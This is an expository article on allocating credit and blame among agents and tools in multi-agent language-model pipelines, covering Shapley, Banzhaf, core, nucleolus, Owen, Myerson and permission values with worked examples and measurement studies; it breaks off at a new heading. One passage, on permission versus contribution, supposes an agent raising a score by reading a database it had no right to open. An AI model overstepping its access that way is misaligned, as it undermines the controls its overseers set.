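# Allocating Credit and Blame in Multi-Agent AI Pipelines

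## What it means to divide credit in a multi-agent pipeline

Credit allocation in a multi-agent pipeline means dividing one joint result among the AI agents and tools that produced it. An agent here is a program built on a large language model that can plan, use other software and act over several steps. A pipeline is several such agents and tools working on one task to produce a single result, such as a report, a piece of software or a diagnosis. A company may need this division to pay the agents' suppliers, a developer may want it for training the agents, and after a mistake people will ask who is responsible. Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members might split the proceeds.

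### From request to assembled answer

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a user asks for a financial analysis of a company. An orchestrator, the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results, receives the request. It sends one subagent to search for market news and corporate filings. A second subagent extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a third runs code on those figures to look for trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. None of the four agents in this example could have produced the analysis alone.

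*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that chooses a role description, an underlying model, a set of tools and a prompt for the subtask when it creates a subagent. The orchestrator makes these choices during the run, so nobody has a complete list of the participants beforehand. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) describes a similar loop with an explicit plan. The plan records which subtasks depend on which, and a subtask starts once its dependencies are complete, so independent ones run in parallel. After combining the results, the orchestrator either sets a new intermediate goal and repeats the loop or stops with a final answer.

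Tools also take part in a pipeline, and they differ little from subagents. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system with one shared library of callable entries, each of which may be a search engine, a code interpreter or a subagent with its own context. It is therefore convenient to use "contributor" for anything that receives a share of the credit, whether that is an agent, a tool or the firm behind it.

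Usually someone grades only the finished product, and that score doesn't show what each agent contributed. If the financial analysis gets seven out of ten, the search may have been excellent and the summary clumsy, or a careful orchestrator may have rescued a poor search. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the task of recovering each agent's part the contribution attribution problem. They say the task is difficult because agents pass on, rewrite and combine one another's text, so the final answer depends on a whole sequence of actions and messages.

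Comparing whole teams helps only a little in dividing credit among their members. Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. All the orchestrators had the same pool of models to use as subagents, and none could call tools or answer the tasks themselves. The average score ranged from about 25 with the weakest orchestrator to about 50 with the strongest, while the models in the pool averaged between 18 and 24 when working alone. Orchestration clearly matters a great deal, but each orchestrator picked its own subagents, so the teams differed in more than their orchestrator. The 25-point gap between two teams therefore doesn't show how much credit any one agent deserves.

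### Coalitions, values and a small example

Game theorists divide a team score into individual shares by asking what would have happened with fewer participants. A coalition *S* is any subset of the full set of contributors *N*, including the empty set and *N* itself. The value function *v* assigns each coalition a number *v*(*S*) for what it would achieve by itself, with *v* = 0 for the empty coalition. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines *v*(*S*) as the amount the members can be sure of winning whatever the others do.

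The same agents can do well on one task and badly on the next, so a pipeline has no fixed score to divide. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the value of a coalition *S* as the average score when only the agents in *S* are present, taken over a range of tasks and over the randomness in the models' output. The score can be task success or another measure, such as the number of tokens (units of text) the system uses.

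The marginal contribution of contributor *i* to a coalition *S* that does not yet contain it is the amount by which the value rises when *i* joins:

*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)

When *S* is everyone else on the team, this is the leave-one-out contribution, *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). It measures how much the team would lose without *i*.

Suppose a pipeline has an orchestrator O and two workers, A and B, which search different but partly overlapping sets of sources for a report. The report is worth 60 with O and one worker, and 90 with O and both workers, measured for example in dollars from a client or points from a grader. In symbols, *v*(OA) = *v*(OB) = 60 and *v*(OAB) = 90. Every other coalition is worth 0, because without O no agent turns the request into subtasks or assembles the findings, and O alone has no findings to assemble. O is an essential agent, meaning that the pipeline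 produces nothing without it.

The marginal contributions depend heavily on who is already there.

| Contributor | Joining nobody | Joining one other | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 60 with A, 60 with B | 90 |
| A | 0 | 60 with O, 0 with B | 30 |
| B | 0 | 60 with O, 0 with A | 30 |

The last column gives the leave-one-out contributions. The team loses 90 without O. It loses 30 without A, since O and B still produce 60, and likewise loses 30 without B. These losses add up to 150, but there is only 90 to divide. The extra 60 comes from double counting. The 30 that only A can add is counted in both A's contribution and O's, because A's work is useless without O. B's 30 is counted twice for the same reason.

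Scaling the three numbers down in proportion until they add up to 90 gives O 54 and each worker 18, but there is no reason given for preferring that split to equal thirds. Another approach is to add the contributors one at a time and credit each with the increase in value when it joins. These increases always sum to 90, but they depend on the order. If O joins first, then A, then B, the increases are 0, 60 and 30. If O joins last, O is credited with all 90. The Shapley value, the best-known rule in the field, averages each contributor's increases over all the orders.

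The zeros in the example may be misleading. Lu and colleagues point out that removing an orchestrator often leaves a system that cannot run. Researchers commonly give such a coalition a value of zero, which can conflate an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. O would get the same 90 whether it planned brilliantly or merely forwarded messages that A and B could not otherwise exchange. Jiang and colleagues also question the set notation, because the same subset of agents may do better or worse depending on the order in which they act and on who reads whose output. *v*(OA) is therefore well defined only once someone specifies how O and A would work together without B.

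### Where the methods come from

This example is a version of one in Shapley's 1967 paper, in which a landlord owns a cornfield and several peasants own no land. The crop is worth *f*(1) with one labourer and *f*(2) with two, and no group without the landlord can grow anything. If there are two peasants, and *f*(1) = 60 and *f*(2) = 90, the two examples are identical, with the landlord as O and the peasants as A and B.

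People were dividing joint costs before they had this notation. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built multipurpose dams, proposed methods for dividing their costs. The survey *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* shows that for some large classes of problem these methods coincide with a method from cooperative game theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the value function in 1944, under the name "characteristic function", and Shapley published his value in 1953. In 1962 the economist Martin Shubik suggested reading Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions that a firm could use to charge joint costs to its departments. He looks back on that proposal in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984).

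A separate line of work began in reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward. Jiang and colleagues distinguish temporal credit assignment, which identifies the earlier action that led to a later reward, from structural credit assignment, which identifies the agent that did. Wolpert and Tumer proposed difference rewards for the structural problem in 2001. These compare the whole system's reward with the reward it would have earned if one agent's contribution were removed or held at a fixed setting, a method close to leave-one-out. COMA, a 2018 method by Foerster and colleagues, uses a central network to estimate such comparisons during training. Since about 2025, researchers have applied both traditions to pipelines of language models, where running the pipeline once more can require many more model calls.

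### Payment, training and blame

Shubik doubted that one division could serve every purpose. A firm's tax collector, creditors and managers want different things from its accounts, so he thought it might reasonably keep at least three sets of books. His example is a multinational oil company that assigns its costs and revenues to keep taxes low. Under the tax arrangements of the time, even a bad manager in Venezuela would almost certainly report enormous profits, while a competent manager in Britain was expected to report losses. These figures made sense for the tax return but didn't show how well the managers had performed. Credit shares in a pipeline have the same problem, because different people use them for payment, training or assigning blame.

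**Payment** requires shares that add up to the amount being divided. If a client pays 90, an operator who pays by leave-one-out owes 150 and loses 60. Game theorists call this requirement efficiency, or budget balance when the total is money; "full allocation" is a plainer name. Contributors who can take their services elsewhere must also find their shares worth accepting, and the parties must agree on when the work counts as done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses verification to mark that moment: once a delegator has checked a subtask against its specification, the payment goes out and the agent's reputation changes. This check settles whether A did what O asked, but not how much of the 90 that work was worth, so the parties also need either a price agreed in advance or a rule for sharing.

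**Training** requires a reward that changes when the agent's own behaviour changes. Equal thirds would work as payment but fail here. If B produces nothing and the report's value falls from 90 to 60, all three rewards fall from 30 to 20, and the learning algorithm cannot distinguish B from A. Leave-one-out lowers B's reward from 30 to 0. The algorithm compares an agent's rewards from one attempt to the next, so rewards of 90, 30 and 30 do no harm by exceeding the total. Training can also use negative rewards, whereas a supplier that received a negative payment would probably leave. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to split one system score into rewards for the separate agents, treats a negative value as a sign that an agent's actions make the system worse. Training also requires calculating rewards repeatedly, so a rule that needs too much computation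 may be impractical. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which also trains with Shapley-based rewards, identifies credit assignment as a main obstacle to training multi-agent teams.

Blame usually concerns one event. Suppose A misreads a filing, the report gives the wrong revenue and the client loses money. An average over hundreds of tasks may still correctly show A as a valuable worker. To find the error, someone needs the record of that run: what A extracted, what O received and whether O had any reason to check. Credit and blame also depend on the choice of score. Lu and colleagues audited a medical pipeline and found that agents which improved diagnostic accuracy could lower the pipeline's score for ethical conduct, so the same agent might earn credit on one measure and blame on the other.

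Full allocation is useful for dividing payment but can cause problems when dividing blame. If the shares of a loss must add up to the whole loss, each extra subagent tends to reduce the average share, until nobody's share is large enough for them to care. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, refers to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many took part. As a way around it, the paper looks to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without requiring the injured party to first divide the fault among the firm's employees.

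### Contribution, permission and the duty to answer

A share of credit describes how much a contributor affected the result. It does not establish whether the contributor was allowed to act or who is accountable for the outcome.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses separate records for accountability and permission. An ownership record ties an agent to the human responsible for it, and a delegation record gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. The right expires at the end of that period, but Alice remains the accountable owner. Neither record shows whether the trades made money.

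Permission and contribution are also assessed at different times. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), software checks the chain of delegations while the pipeline runs to decide whether an agent may take an action. The conditions can include a region or a maximum chain length. Contribution can be measured only once there is a result. An agent can therefore contribute a lot through an action it had no permission to take. Suppose B raises the report's score from 60 to 90 by reading a database it had no right to open. Its leave-one-out contribution is still 30, and a developer who trained B on that number alone would teach it to do the same again.

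*Intelligent AI Delegation* assigns responsibility along the chain of contracts. Each party answers to the one above it for the whole task it accepted, including any part it delegated, and then seeks recourse from the party below. If B's mistake ruins the report, the client turns to the operator of O, with whom it has an agreement, and that operator may then claim against the operator of B. This holds whatever O's share of the credit. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation places a human expert in the chain only to absorb liability. The expert is then held responsible for an outcome they had no meaningful control over and may not have contributed to.

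## Allocation rules and the axioms behind them

An allocation rule is a formula that takes a pipeline's value function and returns a share for each contributor. Equal thirds is one of infinitely many such rules. Game theorists usually narrow the choice by listing requirements, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet in every possible game, then working out which rules meet them all. Another approach is to look for divisions that no group of contributors could improve on by working on its own.

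### Four axioms and the Shapley value

Write φᵢ(*v*) for the share that a rule gives to contributor *i* in the game *v*. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, state the four axioms behind the Shapley value:

- Full allocation: the shares of all contributors add up to *v*(*N*).
- Symmetry: if *i* and *j* add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, then φᵢ(*v*) = φⱼ(*v*).
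- Null player: if *i* adds nothing to any coalition, then φᵢ(*v*) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(*v* + *w*) = φᵢ(*v*) + φᵢ(*w*), where *v* + *w* is the game in which each coalition is worth the sum of its values in *v* and *w*.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four, the Shapley value. Written as a formula, its average over the *n*! orders of joining is:

φᵢ(*v*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

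The sum runs over every coalition *S* that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of members in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of *S*, and no other contributors, come before *i*. With three contributors, that fraction is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 for each *S* with one member, and 1/3 when *S* contains both other contributors.

In the running example, O adds 60 to either worker alone and 90 to both together, so its Shapley value is 60/6 + 60/6 + 90/3 = 50. A adds 60 to O alone and 30 to O and B together, so its Shapley value is 60/6 + 30/3 = 20, and B's is the same.

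The uniqueness proof is short and explains these numbers. The economist John Harsanyi showed that any game can be written as a sum of simple games. In each simple game, one coalition earns a fixed amount, its "dividend", once all its members are present, and anyone else who joins adds nothing. The running example has a dividend of 60 for O and A, another 60 for O and B, and −30 for all three, because the workers' sources overlap. The first three axioms determine every player's share of a simple game. Outsiders are null players and get zero, the members are symmetric and get equal amounts, and the amounts must add up to the dividend. By additivity, each player's share of the full game is the sum of their shares of the simple games. O gets 30 + 30 − 10 = 50, and each worker gets 30 − 10 = 20.

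### Trying the axioms on a pipeline

Even when there is a payment to divide, full allocation is less obvious if the full team is not the best team. Suppose A and B return contradictory findings, and the report is worth 60 with either worker alone but only 50 with both. Full allocation divides the 50 that the client pays. A variant of the axiom divides the most that the contributors could have earned by regrouping, here 60, because nobody should lose when O calls one worker too many. The operator would then have to find the missing 10 elsewhere. No rule can satisfy both this variant and additivity.

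The symmetry axiom gives A and B equal shares because they have the same effect on the report. The shares stay equal even if A runs on a model ten times as expensive, unless the value function already subtracts running costs. Czarnecki and colleagues give a different reason to doubt the axiom. Some credit comes only in whole units, such as seats on a committee, so two contributors who jointly create one unit can't each receive half of it.

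Rounding the Shapley value can also fail. In an example from the same paper, a group of three players creates two units and a separate pair creates one. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for each player in the group of three and 1/2 for each player in the pair, so giving the units to the players with the highest shares leaves the pair with nothing. Czarnecki and colleagues instead hand out one unit at a time and recalculate what the remaining players can claim, which gives the pair its unit.

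The null player axiom would give nothing to a fact-checking agent that never changes a report. That may be reasonable if the agent is useless, but it is less so if the test tasks happened to contain no errors for it to catch. In that case, a wider range of tasks would give it a positive share. An agent also isn't a null player if it contributes to a smaller team, even if removing it from the full team makes no difference. Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, give positive shares even to managers who produce nothing themselves, provided that the productive workers need their consent.

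Additivity lets an operator settle each job separately. Suppose A and B also do a second job worth 60, which needs both of them and doesn't involve O. The Shapley values for that job are 0 for O and 30 each for A and B. Adding these to the 50, 20 and 20 from the report gives everyone 50, the same result as dividing the combined 150 at once. Additivity is also convenient for measurement. Lu and colleagues average each coalition's value over many tasks, so the resulting Shapley values equal the average of those for the separate tasks.

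Convenience is a weaker justification than fairness, and additivity is the axiom researchers most readily give up. Additivity also fails when units can't be divided. If player 1 receives the only unit in one game, additivity gives player 1 both units when the game is played twice, which Czarnecki and colleagues call clearly undesirable.

In 1985 Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity. He replaced additivity with monotonicity, which requires that a contributor's share not fall if the game changes so that the contributor's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry and full allocation. The null player axiom follows from these three, since a null player has the same marginal contributions as a member of a team that produces nothing.

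Monotonicity is easier to defend to a supplier than additivity. Suppose B's owner installs a better model, which raises the value of the report from 60 to 70 when only O and B work on it, and from 90 to 100 when all three do. The Shapley values become 55 for O, 20 for A and 25 for B. A's share stays at 20 because A still adds 60 when it joins O alone and 30 when it joins O and B. However, B's owner receives only half of the 10 that the upgrade added, and O receives the other half although O has not changed.

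The Banzhaf value keeps symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity but gives up full allocation. The lawyer John Banzhaf used the idea in the 1960s to measure power in weighted voting. The value gives equal weight to every coalition of the other contributors, so with three contributors each of the four coalitions has a weight of 1/4. O gets (0 + 60 + 60 + 90)/4 = 52.5, and each worker gets (0 + 60 + 0 + 30)/4 = 22.5.

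These shares add up to 97.5, which is 7.5 more than the report is worth. In other pipelines the total is too low. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, considers a team that produces nothing unless everyone is present. If such a team has three members and is worth 90, the Banzhaf values add up to only 67.5. An operator could scale the Banzhaf values to the right total, but the scaled rule would no longer be additive. The unscaled values are more useful for comparing agents than for dividing credit among them.

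### Divisions that no group would leave

A division can meet all four axioms and still give some group less than it could earn by itself. The core is the set of divisions that avoid this. It contains every list of shares *x* that adds up to *v*(*N*) and gives each coalition *S* a total of at least *v*(*S*). Maschler, Potters and Tijs (1992) explain its appeal with the example of shared costs, where it is hard to imagine parties agreeing to pay more for a joint facility than they would pay for the same benefits separately.

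In the running example, O and A could earn 60 without B, so a core division must give them at least 60 of the 90. That leaves B with at most 30, and the same reasoning limits A to 30. Each worker can therefore receive anything from 0 to 30, and O receives the remaining 30 to 90. In general, no core division gives a contributor more than its leave-one-out contribution, because the others could otherwise do better without it.

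The Shapley division of 50, 20, 20 lies inside this core. A Shapley division can fall outside the core in some games, but never in convex ones, where each contributor adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one within it. Agents that depend on one another's work usually meet this condition, but agents with overlapping abilities usually don't. This example isn't convex, because A adds 60 to O alone but only 30 to O and B together.

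Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose any two of three agents can earn the full 90 and the third adds nothing. Each pair would have to receive at least 90. Adding up the three pairs counts every agent twice, so the shares would have to total at least 135, but only 90 is available. The usual answer is the least core, which lets some coalitions receive less than they could earn on their own but makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. Here each agent gets 30, so each pair receives 60 and is 30 short.

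When the core contains many divisions, another rule is needed to choose one. In *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*, Schmeidler (1969) proposed looking first at the worst-treated coalition. A coalition's excess is what it receives minus what it could earn alone. The nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest excess as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on until only one division is left.

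Suppose workers A and B in the running example receive *a* and *b*. A alone has an excess of *a*, and O and B together have an excess of 30 − *a*. Raising *a* increases the first excess and reduces the second by the same amount, so the smaller of the two is largest when *a* = 15. The same calculation gives *b* = 15. The nucleolus therefore gives 60 to O and 15 to each worker, and every coalition gets at least 15 more than it could earn on its own.

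The nucleolus always lies in the least core, as *The Lexicographic Kernel of a Cooperative Game* notes, provided that the definition allows negative shortfalls, which occur in this example. Maschler and colleagues point out that the nucleolus is only one way of choosing a point in the core, and mention the core's centre of gravity as another. Here the centre of gravity is also 60, 15, 15.

The nucleolus is not additive, and this could matter in practice. In the second job, A and B earn 60 without O. If the operator settles the jobs separately, the nucleolus gives O, A and B 60, 15 and 15 for the first job and 0, 30 and 30 for the second, for totals of 60, 45 and 45. If the operator settles both jobs together at the end of the month, any two contributors could earn 60 without the third, and the nucleolus gives everyone 50, so O loses 10 because of the billing schedule.

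### Interchangeable workers

The two approaches differ most when the workers are perfect substitutes. Suppose A and B search the same sources, so that *v*(OA) = *v*(OB) = *v*(OAB) = 90.

| Rule | Partly overlapping workers | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50, 20, 20 | 60, 15, 15 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 52.5, 22.5, 22.5 | 67.5, 22.5, 22.5 |
| Core | 0 to 30 for each worker, the rest for O | 90, 0, 0 only |
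| Nucleolus | 60, 15, 15 | 90, 0, 0 |

The core gives O everything. O can earn the whole 90 with either worker, so a worker who asks for a share can be replaced by the other. Anyone who favours average contributions will find this hard to accept, because A and B receive nothing even though O earns nothing without at least one of them. Shapley describes his value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. On that reading, each worker has a one in six chance of joining when O is the only member, so each receives 90/6 = 15.

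The argument for stability starts from the fact that O and A could gain by dropping B. The Shapley value gives them 75 in total, but they could earn 90 without B, and a split of 70 for O and 20 for A would leave both better off. How serious this threat is depends on how they would divide the 90. If they applied the Shapley value again to the team of two, each would get 45, and O would lose 15 because A would no longer have a competitor.

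One could also question the assumption of random order. In most pipelines the orchestrator acts first and calls the workers, so four of the six orders in the average never occur. Averaging over only the two orders that begin with O would give 0, 45, 45 in the original example, which gives O no credit even though the workers need it. A defender of the Shapley value has to treat the orders as a way to consider each contributor equally, not as a description of how the pipeline runs.

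The core limits each worker to zero credit only if the value function leaves out the tasks on which a backup is needed. Suppose each worker independently fails on one task in ten. A report with one worker is then worth 81 on average, and a report with both is worth 89.1. Each worker's leave-one-out contribution is therefore 8.1, and the core allows each worker any credit up to that amount.

Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, apply the case for stability to people whose work AI systems use. When a chatbot answers from several web pages, or a video model combines several performers' likenesses, the platform might share what it earns with the creators. The value of a group of creators is what the answer or video would have earned with only their material. Harris and colleagues choose the least core because it minimises any group's incentive to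 leave, and they compare it to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone. They argue that the Shapley value generally lacks this property.

They define the largest shortfall so that it can't go below zero, and where several divisions remain, they pick the one with the smallest sum of squared shares. They say the resulting rule satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except linearity, which is additivity extended to weighted sums. In the running example, the rule gives 30, 30, 30. This division is stable because no group could earn more alone, but many other divisions are stable too, and the rule picks this one because its shares are equal. O, the essential agent, therefore gets the same amount as each of the two workers, even though it could partly replace either of them, and its share is the lowest the core permits.

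The experiments suggest that stable divisions may be rare when sources overlap. In one set of test questions, a language model could find the answer in a single document or by combining two to ten others. Two separate groups could then each earn the whole reward, and no division can give both of them more than half. Across 4,096 randomly chosen groups of documents for each question, one standard method left a shortfall of about 0.47 of the total reward at the 99th percentile, and about 0.64 on a second set of questions. The least core makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, but a group that could earn the whole reward alone still has a strong reason to leave if it receives only half.

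Harris and colleagues also show that small errors in the value function can have large effects. Suppose there are 32 creators, and a particular sixteen are both necessary and sufficient for a good answer. If the platform wrongly believes that the other sixteen would also be sufficient, it misjudges only about one coalition in 65,000, but the least core then gives half the reward to creators who contributed nothing.

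Requiring stability can also leave an agent worse off after it improves. Suppose a client wants two reports worth 60 each, and each report needs one of two searchers and one of two writers. Every core division pays both searchers the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 60, and gives each writer the rest of the 60. If the first searcher then improves enough to supply both writers, the second is no longer necessary and gets nothing. But either writer could still earn 60 by working with the unpaid searcher, so each writer must receive 60. That uses up the whole 120, so the first searcher gets nothing and loses whatever it earned before it improved.

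If one of the writers had improved instead, the same reasoning would have left both writers with nothing. Whatever the starting division, at least one of these improvements would reduce the share of the agent that improved. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) proves that with four or more contributors, every rule that always chooses from the core will sometimes reduce a member's share when a coalition it belongs to becomes more valuable. Young had already shown this for five or more. With three contributors, infinitely many core rules avoid the problem. Under the Shapley value, all four agents start with 30. After the first searcher improves, it and the two writers get 35 each, while the second searcher falls to 15.

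Which approach fits better probably depends on whether the contributors can leave. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, pairs the Shapley value with credit assignment among agents and the core with the stability of a credit scheme. A subagent that its operator owns and runs can't take its work elsewhere, so the core's constraints guard against a departure that can't happen, and average contribution is the more natural measure. Independent suppliers can leave, and so can publishers that can block a chatbot from their pages. Even then, the platform isn't a contributor in the game that Harris and colleagues describe, so a group of creators that left would earn its *v*(*S*) only if another platform offered the same terms.

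### Ownership, links and authority

All the rules so far treat contributors as separate parties who can combine in any way. Real pipelines have owners, communication channels and chains of command, and game theorists have built each of these into variants of the Shapley value.

Guillermo Owen's 1977 version is for contributors who belong to groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one directly after another. If one vendor owns both A and B, four orders remain: OAB, OBA, ABO and BAO. O adds nothing in the first two and 90 in the others, so it gets 45. Each worker gets 22.5, which gives the vendor 45 in total, compared with 40 when the rule treats its agents separately. The vendor gets more because O now faces a single party that it needs.

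If O and A share an owner instead, the Owen value gives O 52.5, A 22.5 and B 15. Their owner's total rises from 70 to 75, and B's share falls from 20 to 15. Because the shares change with ownership even though the agents' work does not, the Owen value is plausible as a prediction of what firms would negotiate but a poor guide to which agent deserves a better model or more training.

In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), Roger Myerson based his allocation rule on a network of links showing which contributors can communicate with each other. Selçuk and Suzuki define the Myerson value as the Shapley value of a restricted game, in which a coalition whose members are not all connected is worth only the sum of its connected parts. Myerson showed that this is the only rule under which the members of each connected group divide exactly what that group earns, and adding or removing a link changes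 the shares of the two contributors at its ends by the same amount.

If O has links to A and B, as in an ordinary pipeline with a central orchestrator, the Myerson value is still 50 for O and 20 each for A and B. The missing link between the workers makes no difference because A and B are worth nothing without O. If O can reach B only through A, however, O and B alone are worth 0, and the shares become 40 for O, 40 for A and 10 for B. A's share doubles because it passes messages between O and B. Adding a direct link between O and B raises each of their shares by 10 and reduces A's by 20.

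Lu and colleagues include Owen and Myerson values among the possible ways to weight coalitions in a language-model pipeline, and they draw the network from the system's own communication structure. Developers who do the same should keep in mind that someone chose that structure. If O could have contacted B directly at no extra cost, A's additional 20 rewards its position in the network rather than its searches.

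Permission values account for some contributors having authority over others. In the version by Gilles and colleagues, a contributor can act only if all its superiors are in the coalition, and the Shapley value is applied to what each coalition can earn under that rule. The paper gives the example of a seller who values an object at $10 and two buyers who value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley value gives the first buyer about $1.67. If the first buyer owns the object and the seller needs their consent to sell it, the first buyer's share rises to about $13.33, the same as the seller's.

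Now suppose A and B each produce work worth 40 without any help, but neither may act without O's consent. When the workers' outputs add up, the rule divides each worker's output equally between that worker and all its superiors. A and B therefore get 20 each, and O gets 40 although it produces nothing. Longer chains of command leave less for the people or agents at the bottom. With a second manager above O, each 40 is divided three ways, so the workers get about 13.3 each and the two managers about 26.7 each.

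Other versions change who must consent. One requires approval from only one direct superior, which would suit a pipeline where either of two supervising agents can release a subtask. Van den Brink surveys later extensions and their application to auctions and hierarchical firms. *The Permission-Owen Value* combines permission with group membership, for liability cases in which groups cause harm through a series of wrongful acts.

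Whether O's authority deserves credit depends on how O uses it. If O reads each request and refuses the bad ones, its judgement should already appear in the value function, because the output would be worse without it. If O approves everything, it receives the 40 only because of its position. Scoring the pipeline at zero because the software crashes without O has the same effect as a veto, so O again receives 40 even if A and B could do their work alone.

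## How an agent's contribution is measured

The allocation rules all start from a value function, which the developer has to supply. The running example simply assumed that *v*(OA) = 60. To measure it, a developer has to decide what B's absence means, run the altered pipeline on a range of tasks and score the results. Lu and colleagues distinguish three choices: the intervention, meaning what happens to an agent that counts as absent; the weight on each coalition; and the metric. Two developers who choose differently can both calculate correct Shapley values for the same pipeline and still disagree about which agent matters most.

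### Four interventions

Removal runs the pipeline without the agent. Simulated removal leaves the pipeline unchanged and uses another language model as a judge to estimate how the pipeline would have done without the agent. Model replacement keeps the agent's role, prompt and tools but runs it on a different model. Prompt optimisation gives the agent a better prompt, so it measures how much the agent could still improve.

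Lu and colleagues use one formula for all four interventions. Let *S* be the set of agents that have undergone the intervention, and *v*ᵇ(*S*) the pipeline's average score with those agents changed. The effect of also applying the intervention to agent *i* is *v*ᵇ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*ᵇ(*S*). Removing a useful agent lowers the pipeline's score, so its effect under removal is negative.

The choice of intervention can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose the report's value is 90. Removing O lowers it by 90 and removing A lowers it by 30, so O has the larger leave-one-out contribution. But moving O to a cheaper model lowers the value by only 5, while the same change to A lowers it by 15, so A ranks higher when agents are replaced instead of removed.

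Replacing an agent with a default model, instead of removing it, also changes the total to be divided. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran all 16 combinations in which each module used either a weak default model or the model under test. Shapley values calculated this way add up to the gain over a system made entirely of default models. If a default team in the running example earned 60, the Shapley values would divide only the remaining 30 of the client's payment of 90, and the first 60 would have to be divided by some other rule.

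### Removal compared with replacement

Lu and colleagues tried the interventions on four sets of tasks. PlanCraft tests planning through Minecraft crafting, WorkBench covers office work such as calendars and email, BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five workers with different roles. In one layout the workers had no contact with each other, and in a second they shared findings as peers. The third layout had an orchestrator in charge, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with links between peers. The main teams ran on GPT-5.4, with GPT-OSS-120B as the replacement. No team had more than six agents, so running every coalition to calculate exact Shapley values was feasible.

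The paper uses normalised entropy to describe how evenly each intervention spreads credit. It is 0 when one agent has all the credit and 1 when all agents share it equally. A 50, 20, 20 split scores about 0.91. The table gives the figures for PlanCraft in the two layouts with an orchestrator, and the cost of testing every coalition once in all four layouts.

| Intervention | Spread, orchestrator only | Spread, orchestrator and peer links | Cost |
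|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.58 | 0.60 | $705 |
| Simulated removal | 0.42 | 0.42 | $27 |
| Model replacement | 0.93 | 0.82 | $912 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.81 | 0.73 | $2,719 |

Measuring contribution by removing agents concentrates credit on the orchestrator. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it hurt task success more than removing any other agent, with a Shapley value between −16 and −34 percentage points. Replacing the orchestrator's model had an effect of only −4 to +3 points. In teams with an orchestrator, replacement also spread credit more evenly than removal on the other three benchmarks. Without an orchestrator, replacement didn't always spread credit more evenly. Among PlanCraft workers who shared findings as peers, it scored 0.47 for evenness, compared with 0.71 for removal.

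An agent can also be essential but have little room to improve. On LiveCodeBench, only one worker, the Coder, could edit the solution. Removing it lowered the score by more than 60 points in the two layouts without an orchestrator, but giving it a better prompt raised the score by only 2 or 3.

An agent's replacement score depends on which model replaces it. Lu and colleagues repeated the PlanCraft test with five smaller models and found that the rankings changed, particularly among the less important agents. Within one model family, versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters made about equally good substitutes. The weakest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. Any report of a replacement score should therefore name the substitute.

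### Asking a judge model

Simulated removal takes little compute because nobody has to run the smaller teams, but it was unreliable in Lu and colleagues' tests. The judge models were wrong about the outcome in 30 to 52% of PlanCraft cases, usually because they predicted success where the real run failed.

The judges did better at ordering coalitions than at estimating their values. In PlanCraft teams with a central orchestrator and no links between workers, the rank correlation between estimated and measured values was 0.67 to 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The estimates were less accurate than giving every coalition the true average. Once the workers could talk to each other, the rank correlation fell to 0.14 for one judge and roughly zero for the others. When agents were actually removed, repeated runs agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, so chance variation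 explains only a small part of the gap.

Using a stronger judge didn't help, as GPT-5.4 overestimated the smaller teams more than GPT-5-mini did. Lu and colleagues also tried giving the judge a detailed rubric, asking it to revise its answers and taking a vote among several answers, but none of these consistently improved the estimates.

*Agent That Matters*, a separate study of the software-writing pipeline MetaGPT, likewise found that simulating an agent's removal was not an adequate substitute for actually removing it. The simulation also substantially increased token use in that study, whereas Lu and colleagues found that it took much less compute, so whether it saves compute probably depends on how the developer sets up the judging.

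### Which coalitions to run

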